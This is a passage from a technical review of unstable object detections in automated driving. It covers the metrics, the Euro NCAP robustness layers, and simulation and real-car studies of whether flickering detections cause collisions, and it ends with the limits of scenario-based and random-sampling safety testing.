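| Raising brightness and contrast | +0.1 to +0.4 | −0.7 to +0.1 |
| Strong WebP compression | +0.4 to +0.7 | +0.5 to +1.8 |
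| Sharpening edges | +1.1 to +3.6 | +2.0 to +8.3 |
| WebP compression and sharpening | +1.3 to +5.1 | +3.2 to +8.6 |
| Mirroring the image | −10.1 to −5.3 | −28.4 to −19.3 |

Smoothing didn't help, which suggests that sensor noise was not the main cause of the instability in these videos, although smoothing also removes detail that a detector needs. Sharpening helped most, but it also raised accuracy, so it may have raised more people's scores well above the threshold without making the scores steadier.

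The loss of 19 to 28 points from mirroring looks like an error, because developers routinely train detectors on mirrored copies of their images. Comparing the mirrored boxes with unmirrored labels would produce a loss of that kind.

#### A scene in which nothing moves

The other study, *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, came closer to isolating the causes of unstable detections. The researchers pointed a fixed security camera at a display of model people and cars, ran YOLOv5 on the frames and removed possible causes one after another. They measured the largest change in the number of correct detections from one frame to the next, as a share of the objects present.

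| Conditions | Largest change between frames |
|---|---|
| Compressed video, fluorescent light | 17.4% |
| Uncompressed frames, fluorescent light | 13.0% |
| Uncompressed frames, flicker-free light | 8.7% |

These percentages match four, three and two objects out of 23. The measure can miss flips, since it compares only totals.

After removing motion, compression and flicker, the researchers suspected the camera itself. A video camera continually adjusts its exposure time and its gain, the electronic amplification of the signal, so that footage looks smooth to people. Users can often set only an upper limit. When the researchers lowered the exposure limit from a quarter of a second to 1/120 of a second, the largest change fell from 13.0% to 8.7%. They called the camera an "unintentional adversary" because they concluded that its adjustments alter the pixels just enough to disturb the detector.

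That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference is one object at the worst moment of each recording. The camera didn't report the exposures it selected, and every frame still contained random sensor noise. Fixing both exposure and gain would have separated the two explanations. The study also cites significance tests as support, but they compare the average number of detections, which can differ even when the counts fluctuate equally.

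The experiment is still useful for studying millimetre-scale changes because the detector's output changed even though the objects did not move. It is the equivalent, with a real camera, of the repeat-render control.

The researchers also retrained the last part of YOLOv5 on 34,000 consecutive frames from traffic, airport and shopping-centre cameras. On a separate road video, the largest change between frames fell from 42.1% to 32.5%. A simple tracker produced 94 tracks after the retraining, down from 157, while the true number was 29.

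The retrained detector also found 9.6% more objects on average in that video. It may have improved because it had seen similar places rather than because the frames were consecutive. Retraining on the same frames with the neighbours removed would have tested that.

### The Stability Index for 3D detectors

A detector can detect an object in every frame and still be unstable, because the box around it may jump, grow or turn. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) proposed the Stability Index, which covers these changes as well as changes in the confidence score. It compares the detector's output for one object in two consecutive frames.

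Since the object itself may have moved, the calculation first expresses each predicted box relative to the true box in the same frame. Only the detector's errors remain, and the index compares them in four parts:

- Confidence is 1 minus the change in score, after dividing that change by the range of scores the detector normally gives.
- Location is the IoU the two boxes would have if they differed only in the position of their centres.
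- Size is the IoU they would have if they differed only in length, width and height.
- Heading is the IoU they would have if they differed only in direction, and it drops to zero if the directions differ by 45 degrees or more.

The four parts combine as

Stability Index = confidence × (location + size + heading) / 3.

If the detector places the box around a 4.5 m long car 10 cm too far forward in one frame and 10 cm too far back in the next, the location part is (4.5 − 0.2) / (4.5 + 0.2) = 0.91. If the predicted length also grows from 4.5 to 4.6 m, the size part is 0.98. With an unchanged heading and a confidence part of 0.9, the index is 0.9 × (0.91 + 0.98 + 1) / 3 = 0.87. If the box had been 10 cm too far forward in both frames, the location part would have been a perfect 1.

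The formula has no detection threshold, so a drop in score from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the index by only about 2%. The index therefore complements the flip rate but can't replace it.

#### Results on Waymo's recordings

Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recordings from automated vehicles. The LiDAR frames are a tenth of a second apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 m in that time. The accuracy figures are mean average precision with an extra penalty for wrong headings.

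| Detector | Vehicles: accuracy | Vehicles: stability | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 72.84 | 80.84 | 54.64 | 62.03 |
| CenterPoint | 73.73 | 80.52 | 69.50 | 68.40 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 77.19 | 84.26 | 74.21 | 69.50 |
| VoxelNeXt | 77.84 | 84.82 | 76.24 | 74.74 |
| DSVT | 78.82 | 84.90 | 76.81 | 74.58 |
| TransFusion | 79.00 | 82.32 | 76.52 | 69.11 |

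Pedestrians score lower partly because the same jump is a larger fraction of a smaller box. When the box around a car 4.5 m long jumps 10 cm along its length, the location part of the score is 0.96, but the same jump across a pedestrian's box 0.8 m wide gives 0.78.

In Wang and colleagues' figures for the eleven detectors, the more accurate detectors were usually steadier too. The correlation between accuracy and stability is about 0.83 for vehicles and 0.90 for pedestrians, which contradicts their statement that there is "no evident correlation" between the two.

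There are exceptions, though. TransFusion, which combines LiDAR with camera images, was the most accurate on vehicles but clearly less stable than DSVT. The whole difference in stability comes from its confidence scores, which fluctuated more. Its boxes were about as steady in location as DSVT's and steadier in size and heading, which counts against Wang and colleagues' suggested explanation that camera images are a poor guide to exact 3D position.

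#### Training for consistent predictions

To make detectors steadier, the same researchers trained the network on pairs of frames from the same scene, with each frame flipped, rotated and scaled at random. Their method reverses these changes in the output, then penalises the network if its errors on an object differ between the two frames. The penalty applies only during training, so it does not slow the finished detector.

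They gave CenterPoint five extra rounds of this training, and trained a control version for equally long without the penalty.

| Version of CenterPoint | Vehicles: accuracy | Vehicles: stability | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.73 | 80.52 | 69.50 | 68.40 |
| Control | 73.70 | 80.93 | 69.55 | 68.35 |
| Penalty, two copies of one frame | 75.57 | 85.42 | 70.18 | 71.87 |
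| Penalty, frames up to 16 apart | 74.54 | 86.00 | 67.82 | 73.14 |

The control makes this the most convincing of the remedies tested on video and LiDAR recordings. For vehicles, almost nine-tenths of the gain came from penalising the detector when its errors differed between two altered copies of the same frame, which uses no information about time. Pairing more distant frames added a little stability but reduced accuracy, and pedestrian detection was less accurate than in the control.

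Most of the improvement came from steadier confidence scores. A penalty on the score alone raised vehicle stability from 80.93 to 84.04. This is encouraging for objects near the detection threshold, but Wang and colleagues didn't count how many detections stopped flickering. They also didn't test millimetre movements. The random rotations and scalings they used in training move most points in a frame much farther than a few millimetres.

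### The distance at which detection becomes reliable

Scores tend to fluctuate more when an object is far away, so an engineer may want to know how far out the detector is reliable. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Perception Characteristics Distance*. For every image, they calculated a quality value by multiplying the confidence score of the detector's best box by that box's IoU with the true box. A box with a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.75 has a quality of 0.6.

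They then estimated the average quality at each distance and how widely it varies there. The Perception Characteristics Distance is the farthest distance x at which

P(quality at x > q) > p,

where q is the quality the user requires and p is how often the detector has to reach it. Suppose the average quality at 60 m is 0.6 and the user requires 0.5 at least 90% of the time. If the quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the detector passes, because it stays above 0.54 in 90% of images. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that level drops to 0.34 and the detector fails.

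This works as intended only when p is well above 0.5. At p = 0.5, variation has no effect, because the result depends only on the average. Below 0.5, variation helps. A detector with an average quality of 0.45 reaches 0.5 in more than 30% of images if its output varies widely, but not if it is steady. Jiang and colleagues used p = 0.5 and p = 0.3 in their main illustrations. They also averaged the distance over many values of p and q, which may cancel much of the effect of volatility.

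#### Rain and darkness

The data come from the Virginia Smart Road, a test track with towers that produce artificial rain. A car with a camera drove from up to 250 m away towards a red saloon and a pedestrian dummy standing one lane to the side. Neighbouring images in each series are about 0.7 to 1 m apart on average. The table gives the average distance in metres for five detectors, none of which had extra training for the track.

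| Detector | Car: clear day | Car: rainy day | Car: rainy night | Pedestrian: clear day | Pedestrian: rainy day | Pedestrian: rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 |

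For the car, darkness impaired four of the five detectors more than rain did. Deformable DETR had the longest distance on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, so a ranking made in good weather would have poorly predicted the ranking on a rainy night.

Differences of a few metres mean little. GLIP apparently recognised the pedestrian from farther away in the rain, and all five detectors did worse on the pedestrian at night when the streetlights were on. Chance differences between a few drives explain such results better than any benefit of rain or darkness. The amount of rain is also uncertain, because the main text gives 64 mm an hour while the supplement gives 20 and 40.

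These distances are averages over strict and lenient requirements, so a vehicle with a low detection threshold would first detect the pedestrian much earlier. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho in every run to protect it from the rain, and the poncho made it easier to see.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in January 2026, which vary the test conditions in controlled ways. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *INTEGRATING ROBUSTNESS IN EURO NCAP 2026 CRASH AVOIDANCE ASSESSMENT*, explain that manufacturers could tune a system to the exact conditions of the old tests, so that it scored well but did worse after small, realistic changes. In early trials, slight changes to the target's angle or the layout of objects caused disproportionately large changes in how some cars responded.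 The layers account for about 10% of the frontal-collision score.

A layer takes a standard test, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, and changes one condition. The sizes below come from Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026).

| Layer | Size of the variation |
|---|---|
| Driver input | A person takes over the steering from a robot 4 seconds before impact |
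| Target speed | ±5 km/h for cars and motorcycles, −3 to +5 km/h for cyclists, −2 to +3 km/h for pedestrians |
| Target acceleration | ±2 m/s² |
| Target's initial position | ±0.5 m sideways in turning tests, a 25% shorter approach in crossing tests, or ±0.5 seconds of following distance |
| Target heading | 10 or 20 degrees |
| Darkness | 1 lux, for tests normally run by day |
| Headlamp glare | A stationary vehicle with its lights on in the next lane |
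| Clutter | For example, a vehicle beside the target, a traffic sign or a bin |
| Obstruction | A different arrangement of the objects that hide the target |
| Target type, target appearance, weather and low sun | No fixed size |

Euro NCAP treats the first five as tests of decision and control and checks them on a track. It classes the others as perception layers, and for these it relies mainly on evidence from the manufacturers' own road driving.

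Many of the track variations change the time the car has to react more than they change the image. In one case from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the pedestrian dummy crosses at 8 km/h instead of the usual 5. If we ignore acceleration, the dummy covers its 4 m approach in 1.8 seconds instead of 2.9. A car may fail this test because it brakes too late, even if it detects the dummy in every frame.

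#### The effect on a camera and a radar

In *EFFECT OF THE ROBUSTNESS LAYERS DEFINED BY EURO NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested how much the layers affect detection itself. They fitted a saloon with a production camera and a long-range radar, each with built-in software that outputs a list of objects. Following a slightly earlier version of the protocol, they drove the tests that use another car as the target, with and without the layers, and compared the lists with satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm.

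| Layer | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Much lower detection rate, larger errors in distance and speed | No significant effect |
| Target heading | Lower detection rate at 100 to 150 m, larger distance errors up to 100 m | Larger sideways error in one test |
| Clutter | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance error in one test |
| Target speed | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance error in two tests |

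The heading result is the most relevant to small changes in a scene, because the target stays in place and only turns. Turning a car by 10 or 20 degrees exposes more of its side, so the camera's software has to recognise a different shape. Part of the distance error could also arise if the sensor measures to the nearest corner of the turned car while the reference system measures to a fixed point on it.

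Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying better sensors. Their data support this only for the layers they tested and for cars seen from the front or rear. In the crossing tests, both sensors usually failed to detect the other car early enough for researchers to judge a layer's effect. The study included no pedestrians and only one camera, which can't represent every camera on the market.

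#### How far the layers are from a millimetre

The smallest sideways shift among the layers is 0.5 m, which is 500 times as large as a 1 mm step. Turning a 4.5 m long car by 10 degrees about one end moves the other end by 78 cm. The smallest steering movement in Palao and colleagues' early trials shifted the car's path by about 0.2 m, which is still 200 mm.

Even the standard tests allow too much variation for an experiment on millimetre-scale changes. The protocol accepts a run if the car stays within 5 cm of its planned line, and a crossing pedestrian dummy has the same margin. The position of the car or the dummy can therefore differ by up to 10 cm between two runs of the same test.

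Perez and colleagues recorded the position of both cars in each repeated test, so the logs behind that scatter might show whether the camera detected the target in one run and missed it in another where the cars' positions differed by only centimetres. They published averages over stretches of road at least 1 m long, which are too coarse to show this.

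## Whether unstable detections change how the vehicle drives

A planner normally works from a list of tracked objects that combines many frames and often several sensors, so the detector can miss a pedestrian in a few frames without changing the vehicle's path. How well tracking compensates for missed detections is disputed, and depends mostly on how long the misses last.

The experiments on this question altered the object list, replaced the detector, moved road users by a metre or visibly degraded the sensor data. None moved an object or the vehicle by a millimetre, so they can show how an unstable detection affects the driving but not how often a millimetre's movement causes one.

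### The case that the vehicle absorbs single misses

The main defence against unstable detections is the tracker, which keeps objects that the detector briefly misses. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple tracker that accepts an object after one detection and keeps it for a second after the last one. At ten frames a second, the detector could miss a pedestrian in nine frames in a row and the tracker would still report the pedestrian to the planner. For this reason, one of the paper's measures of detection quality penalises a continuous gap more heavily than flickering.

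They also tuned their system against a statistical model of a real detector's errors. In each of five driving scenarios, 100 random samples of these errors caused no collisions. However, they had chosen the settings to achieve that result. Even in an independent test, 100 runs without a collision would show only that the collision rate is probably below about 3%.

A car also responds slowly compared with a camera. If it brakes at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second because of a phantom object, it loses about 1 km/h. If it starts braking a tenth of a second late at 50 km/h, it travels an extra 1.4 m, which matters only in a very close encounter.

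Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested how long a one-step change to the detector affects driving. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, they switched the detector to a higher image resolution for one planning step, then let the drive continue. They chose moments when the switch changed the score of the immediate decision, but the safety score over the next eight seconds stayed the same in 63.7% of 193 cases.

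In CARLA, changing one frame altered the braking score over eight seconds by a median of 83 points, but two runs of the identical system also differed by 63. Only 6 of the 172 changes (3.5%) exceeded the level that 5% of ordinary reruns exceed, which is no more than chance would produce.

### The case that misses do harm

A tracker can fill in missed detections only for objects it is already tracking, so unstable detections can delay its first report of a pedestrian. Suppose it reports a pedestrian only after three detections in a row. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 90% of frames, the delay averages 3.7 frames. At 50%, it averages 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds at ten frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 19 m in that time. Accepting objects after one detection would cut the average delay at 50% to two frames. But the tracker would then also accept every false detection that appears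 for a single frame, and the vehicle might brake for it.

Misses also tend to cluster because their causes last. A parked van, a dark coat or an unusual posture can impair detection in every frame for several seconds. Mütze and colleagues mapped missed objects and found whole regions of a street where a detector kept failing. If a pedestrian goes undetected for longer than the tracker keeps undetected objects, the pedestrian disappears from the planner's list.

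Even a short gap can disturb the predicted path of a road user, as the one-frame misses did in the SORBET experiments with LiDAR.

### Independent and correlated misses

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing five given frames in a row is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds the pedestrian in all five frames or in none, the probability is 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher. At ten frames per second, five frames last half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m.

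Real detectors fall between these extremes. Let r be the probability that a miss is followed by another miss. With the overall miss rate still at 10%, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1 × r⁴, and the flip rate is 2 × 0.1 × (1 − r).

| r | Flip rate | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 18% | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 0.08 |
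| 1 (fully correlated) | 0% | 0.1 |

Among detectors with the same miss rate, the one that flips most often between detecting and missing an object has the fewest long gaps in detection. Rapid flips may therefore be less dangerous than missing the object continuously. Consistency training, which makes a detector's output steadier, could do harm if it reduced the flips without reducing the misses.

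If detections change over millimetres, a moving car would be near the top of the table, because it travels so far between frames that errors in successive frames are almost independent. Trackers handle this kind of error best. They help less when the car creeps or stands still, because successive frames then show nearly the same scene, and a missed pedestrian may stay missed until noise or the pedestrian's movement changes the result.

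Independent misses can also cause harm. If a pedestrian were constantly in view, a detector running at ten frames a second and missing 10% of frames independently would miss the pedestrian in five or more consecutive frames about once every three hours.

### What a second sensor adds

The same reasoning applies to combining sensors, known as fusion. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames, both miss the pedestrian in only 1% of frames when their misses are independent, but in 10% when they miss in the same frames. Some shared misses are likely, since a distant or half-hidden pedestrian covers few pixels and returns few laser points.

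A fusion system that accepts an object from either sensor has fewer misses but more phantom detections than one that requires both sensors to agree. The stricter system would miss the pedestrian in 19% of frames if the sensors' misses were independent.

In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) measured how much combining a camera with LiDAR improves detection in Apollo 7.0, which Baidu released in 2021. They ran 300 five-second simulations with the camera alone, 300 with LiDAR alone and 300 with both. Using both sensors produced far fewer false objects than LiDAR alone, but found only somewhat more of the real ones. In half of the simulations, the combined system found no more than about 60% of the obstacles.

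With both sensors, Apollo detected cars in a median of 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%, and in many simulations it never detected a pedestrian. At a 30% detection rate, independent misses would rarely occur 50 times in a row, so the misses in those simulations must have had lasting causes. The simulator could not supply Apollo with radar data, which might have improved detection.

### A pedestrian Apollo detected too late

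Pham and colleagues generated their scenes by fuzzing, which means making many random changes to a test and keeping those that produce something new. Their program added, removed, swapped or turned road users, changed their speed, or moved them by 1 m, the smallest change of position. The researchers extended selected simulations to 45 seconds to see whether poor detection led to poor driving.

The study reports 11 adverse runs out of 1,200 (0.9%), but the cases it describes add up to 13: eight collisions, one stop for an object that didn't exist and four drives that ended in the wrong place. The 0.9% isn't a failure rate for Apollo, because the program searched for unusual scenes and only some of the runs were extended.

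Unstable detection caused one of the collisions. Apollo had detected a pedestrian when it planned its first path, but it lost the pedestrian for a few frames and then planned a new path that didn't account for them. Over four seconds, it detected the pedestrian in 45.45% of frames. Detection became reliable only about half a second before the impact, and Apollo braked too late.

This is the clearest case of flickering detections leading to a collision, and it could happen even if the misses were independent. At a miss rate of 55% and ten frames a second, independent misses would produce a gap of at least five frames in 60% of four-second periods. Keeping the lost pedestrian on the list for another second might have prevented the new path.

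Consistently missing an object can be just as dangerous as detecting it intermittently. In another run, Apollo turned left into a deer that it had failed to detect throughout the crossing. Apollo didn't collide when a pedestrian of ordinary height took the deer's place.

### Intermittent and persistent errors

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compared brief and lasting errors in a simulator. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five other cars that had the right of way. The researchers altered the list of vehicles that reached the control software rather than running a detector. They removed a vehicle, invented one, hid part of the view, shifted or rotated the positions, or delayed the whole list.

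The experiment had 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. Excluding invalid runs left 9,661 runs with the injection software switched on and 8,695 baseline runs.

The software applied intermittent errors at random, with a probability between 1% and 50% in each 14.5 ms control cycle. It determined whether to apply a persistent error only once, at the start, and any such error lasted for the whole run.

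| Condition | Odds of a collision, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Intermittent errors | 2.34 times |
| Persistent errors | 3.86 times |
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 times |
| Invented vehicle | 2.23 times |
| List delayed by 0.29 s | no significant change |
| List delayed by 0.58 s | 3.00 times |
| Error probability of 1% or 5% | no significant change |
| Error probability of 50% | 8.53 times |

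The table understates how dangerous persistent errors are. The five probabilities average 18.2%, so about four in five "persistent" runs contained no error, whereas nearly every intermittent run contained several. The published statistics imply that about 1.3% of baseline runs ended in a collision. If the persistent runs without an error had the same collision rate as the baseline runs, about 20% of those with an error must have ended in a collision, compared with about 3% of intermittent runs.

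Another result suggests a problem with the baseline. In the persistent conditions, the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 1.73 m less than the baseline's 8.62 m. Only 18.2% of those runs had an error. To account for the whole difference, the distance in those runs would have had to shrink by an average of 9.5 m, which is impossible because it is more than the baseline distance. Something else must have differed when the injection software was on, so comparing intermittent with persistent errors is more reliable than comparing either with the baseline.

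The intermittent errors were also shorter than a real detector's, since one missed frame from a LiDAR running at ten scans a second lasts about seven of these control cycles. The result supports the view that lasting errors are worse than intermittent ones, but it comes from a single junction and a deliberately simple controller.

### When a different detector changes the braking

Two detectors with similar overall accuracy can miss different objects. Cong and Luong examined how this affects braking. They ran detectors on recorded street scenes and passed the results to a simple controller, which checked a corridor 2.4 m wide for objects and issued a command to keep speed, slow down or brake hard. They scored each command against the braking that the annotated scene required, with penalties for braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing the command.

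In each of ten pairs of detectors, replacing one detector with the other changed this score in some frames. The penalty rose in 37% to 52% of those frames, depending on the pair.

A new detector may worsen about half of the braking decisions it affects, but those can be a small share of all braking decisions. When Cong and Luong kept the same detector and doubled its image resolution from 320 to 640 pixels, the change affected only 792 of 9,181 frames. About 52% of those got worse, or 4.5% of all frames.

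We would also expect a share near 50% from two equally good detectors. If replacing detector A with B makes 52% of the affected frames worse, switching back improves those same frames. Two replacements that hardly changed the share of objects found made 45.5% and 52.4% of affected frames worse. Three clear upgrades still made 41% to 44% worse, but they reduced the total penalty by 31% to 37% because the improvements were larger than the setbacks.

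Both missed objects and false ones caused harm. In one comparison on 85 scenes, 76% of the frames that the higher resolution made worse had an added false object that the controller reacted to. On the full set of 850 scenes, however, too little braking accounted for 60% of the harm under the standard scoring.

Requiring a detection to persist for three frames changed the share of worse decisions by at most 6.8 percentage points. This is weak evidence against trackers, since the number of affected frames could have fallen sharply while the share stayed the same. The study scored each frame's decision separately, so it shows that differences between detectors affect the brake command, but not that they cause collisions.

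### What makes an error harmful

Sadeghi and colleagues' random errors had caused no collisions, so they searched for errors that would. They first hid one vehicle from the planner completely, then shortened the gap in detections as far as they could while the simulated car still crashed. They then restored as many detections as possible and added small errors in position and angle, keeping only versions that still ended in a collision. The table shows the results of the search that penalised continuous gaps.

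| Scenario | Misses in one continuous gap | Misses after adding small errors | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 48 | 1 | 12 cm |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 63 | 2 | 21 cm |
| Right turn | 70 | 6 | 14 cm |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 5 cm |
| Following a vehicle in lane | 172 | 63 | 55 cm |

In the left turn, one missed detection out of 384, combined with position errors averaging 12 cm, was enough to cause a collision. The errors were concentrated at moments when the car was close to the vehicle it hit, and some shifted that vehicle's detected position step by step, which misled the tracker. Following a vehicle in lane was much harder to disrupt because the car only had to adjust its speed.

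An error is therefore most harmful when it affects an object in the vehicle's path and the planner has little room to correct itself. Nascimento and colleagues also found that hiding or inventing the first car in the crossing traffic raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, but doing the same with the third car lowered them.

Such combinations of errors are probably rare. When Sadeghi and colleagues added small random changes to the harmful errors, most of the collisions soon disappeared. The errors were highly likely under their statistical model, but even the most likely sequence of detections can be rare. For example, if a detector has a 90% chance of finding an object in each of 100 independent frames, the most likely sequence is that it finds the object every time, yet the probability of that is only about 0.00003. They acknowledge that they can't calculate how often harmful combinations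 would occur on the road.

Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, ran a similar search on real street scenes. They trained a network to imitate a detector's errors, then looked for plausible errors that would make a learned planner's three-second path collide. For one detector, the collision rate rose from 3.36% with the most typical errors to 6.20% with the selected ones. The selected errors were no larger than the real detector's, and they often made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly.

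Even with this deliberate search, about 94% of scenes had no collision. The planner received the boxes directly, without a tracker that might have filtered out some of the errors. The test also used recorded scenes in which other road users couldn't react, so a planned collision might not have become a real one.

### Tests with a full-size car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026) reports closed-loop tests with a Volkswagen Passat estate car fitted with five cameras and three LiDARs. The car drove itself at 20 km/h on a public street with parked cars while the researchers altered its live sensor data with noise, blur, simulated weather and other effects.

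Of the two driving systems tested, one was a network that steers directly from camera images, and the other grouped LiDAR points into obstacles by their distance from one another. Neither contained a neural object detector, so the results apply only indirectly to the detectors discussed here.

The researchers started each perturbation at its highest strength and reduced the strength if the car failed. Failures included collisions, leaving the road and steering too erratically to start. The published outcomes give these failure rates:

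| System | Failed at the highest strength | Failed at every strength tested |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 15 of 36 perturbations (42%) | none |
| LiDAR | 16 of 20 perturbations (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The strongest perturbations were severe, and most settings had only one run, with 119 runs in total. The percentages are therefore stress-test results and are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

Tests on recorded data predicted these failures poorly. Under one kind of LiDAR noise, the system kept 96% of its original detections in the recordings, yet the car failed at all three noise strengths. When the point cloud was thinned out, the system kept only 74%, but the car completed the route at the highest strength.

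Flickering may explain part of this mismatch. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles vanish from the system's output and reappear a few frames later, and they suggest that even brief misses can cause a collision. In the successful drives, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m on average. They didn't report this figure for the failed drives or measure how long the gaps lasted, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. The recordings from the failed drives could help test it by showing whether long gaps preceded the collisions and whether a tracker with a one-second memory would have bridged them.

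## What small-change sensitivity means for safety evidence from simulation

Developers rely on simulation because they can't drive far enough to demonstrate safety on the road. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) cites estimates that a demonstration at 95% confidence would take about 11 billion miles (17.7 billion km), and developers would have to repeat the test after modifying the system. Simulation replaces most of that distance with a limited number of chosen situations, so each result has to serve as evidence about many untested ones. An unstable detector undermines some of the arguments for generalizing from the tested situations to the untested ones.

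### Why a passed test speaks for its neighbours

Scenario-based testing starts from a class of scenarios, such as "a pedestrian steps off the kerb", and describes it with parameters like position, walking speed and rainfall. Each parameter has a range, and each test uses one value from every range. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) examines the assumptions behind this method. A common one, which the paper calls smoothness, is that slight changes in the parameters cause only slight changes in the property tested, for example how far from the pedestrian the car stops.

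Let g(x) be the gap left between the car and a pedestrian who stands at position x. A precise version of the assumption puts a limit L on how fast the gap can change:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L × (distance from x to y).

If L is 1, moving the pedestrian by 10 cm changes the gap between the stopped car and the pedestrian by at most 10 cm. A test in which the car stops 2 m short of the pedestrian therefore rules out a collision for every pedestrian position less than 2 m from the tested one, so one test covers a circle of road 4 m across.

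Now suppose the detector reports the pedestrian half a second later if the pedestrian stands 1 mm to the side. At 50 km/h the car travels 7 m in that time, so it hits the pedestrian. A 1 mm shift has changed the gap by 7 m, so L is at least 7,000. The passed test now covers only positions within 0.3 mm of the tested one.

A tester can't estimate L reliably from widely spaced tests, because a jump can lie between two of them. In the introductory example, the misses lay between test positions 3 mm apart.

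Neurohr and colleagues conclude that testers can't easily assume smoothness when a vehicle relies on machine-learned perception, because minor changes in the input can cause misclassifications. They cite a survey of adversarial attacks, which supports the claim that abrupt changes exist, but not that a pedestrian's ordinary movement often causes them.

The assumption also concerns the vehicle's behaviour, which can be smoother than the detector's output. If a tracker keeps pedestrians in memory for a second, flickering detections may leave the stopping gap almost unchanged. But behaviour can also be less smooth. Even with perfect detection, a tiny change in timing may change which of two cars goes first at a four-way stop. Testers therefore need to check smoothness in the quantity that decides whether the vehicle passes. They could rerun a hundred passed tests with the pedestrian moved by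 1 mm, 1 cm and 10 cm, and measure how much the gap changes. Because a simulator can introduce millimetre differences of its own, they would compare those changes with the differences between unaltered reruns.

Searches for dangerous scenarios often rely on smoothness as well. A search program measures how dangerous each test was and uses the results to choose a more dangerous one. Neurohr and colleagues point out that dangerous scenarios may form several separate regions, and that a tester who misses one cannot claim to have tested all critical cases. If a detector's misses are scattered millimetres apart, there may be thousands of such regions, each too small for the search to find by following a trend.

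### The cost of testing every position

If a detector's response is not smooth, a tester might try to test every position. A strip of road 3.5 m wide and 50 m long has 700 × 10,000 = 7 million positions on a 5 mm grid.

For single images, that is affordable. A detector that processes 20 images a second would need about four days, plus rendering time. The cost becomes prohibitive as other parameters vary:

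| What the tester varies | Number of tests | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Position, 5 mm grid, one image each | 7 million | 4 days |
| Position, 1 mm grid, one image each | 175 million | 101 days |
| Position, 5 mm grid, a ten-second drive each | 7 million | 2.2 years |
| Position, 5 mm grid, with 10 coats, 10 postures and 10 lighting conditions, one image each | 7 billion | 11 years |

A thousand machines would complete the last row in four days, but every further parameter with ten values multiplies the work by ten again.

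Even the full grid leaves the positions between its points untested. A 5 mm step moves the image of a pedestrian 20 m away by 0.3 pixel (at a focal length of 1,200 pixels), and the detection could disappear and return within that step. A formal proof would cover those positions, but published proofs deal with much simpler networks than a driving detector.

Neurohr and colleagues mention that a coarse grid can leave safety violations undiscovered and that a very fine one can produce many redundant tests. How fine the grid should be depends on how quickly the detector's output changes from one position to the next. Engineers could measure this on a few short lines of positions before choosing a spacing for the whole strip.

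### What random sampling can guarantee

Random sampling avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any assumption about neighbouring positions. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 positions independently at random and the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them. If the true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.1%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%.

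The calculation still holds if the misses are scattered over millimetres. It also doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 3,000 draws are still enough if the tester picks the coat, posture and lighting at random too. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million draws without a miss, or 42 hours of detector time.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Suppose the tester sampled the strip evenly, but half of all real pedestrians stand in the tenth of it nearest the kerb. That tenth then matters five times as much on the road as in the test, so the limit for real pedestrians rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the test included no pedestrians in wheelchairs, it provides no limit for them.

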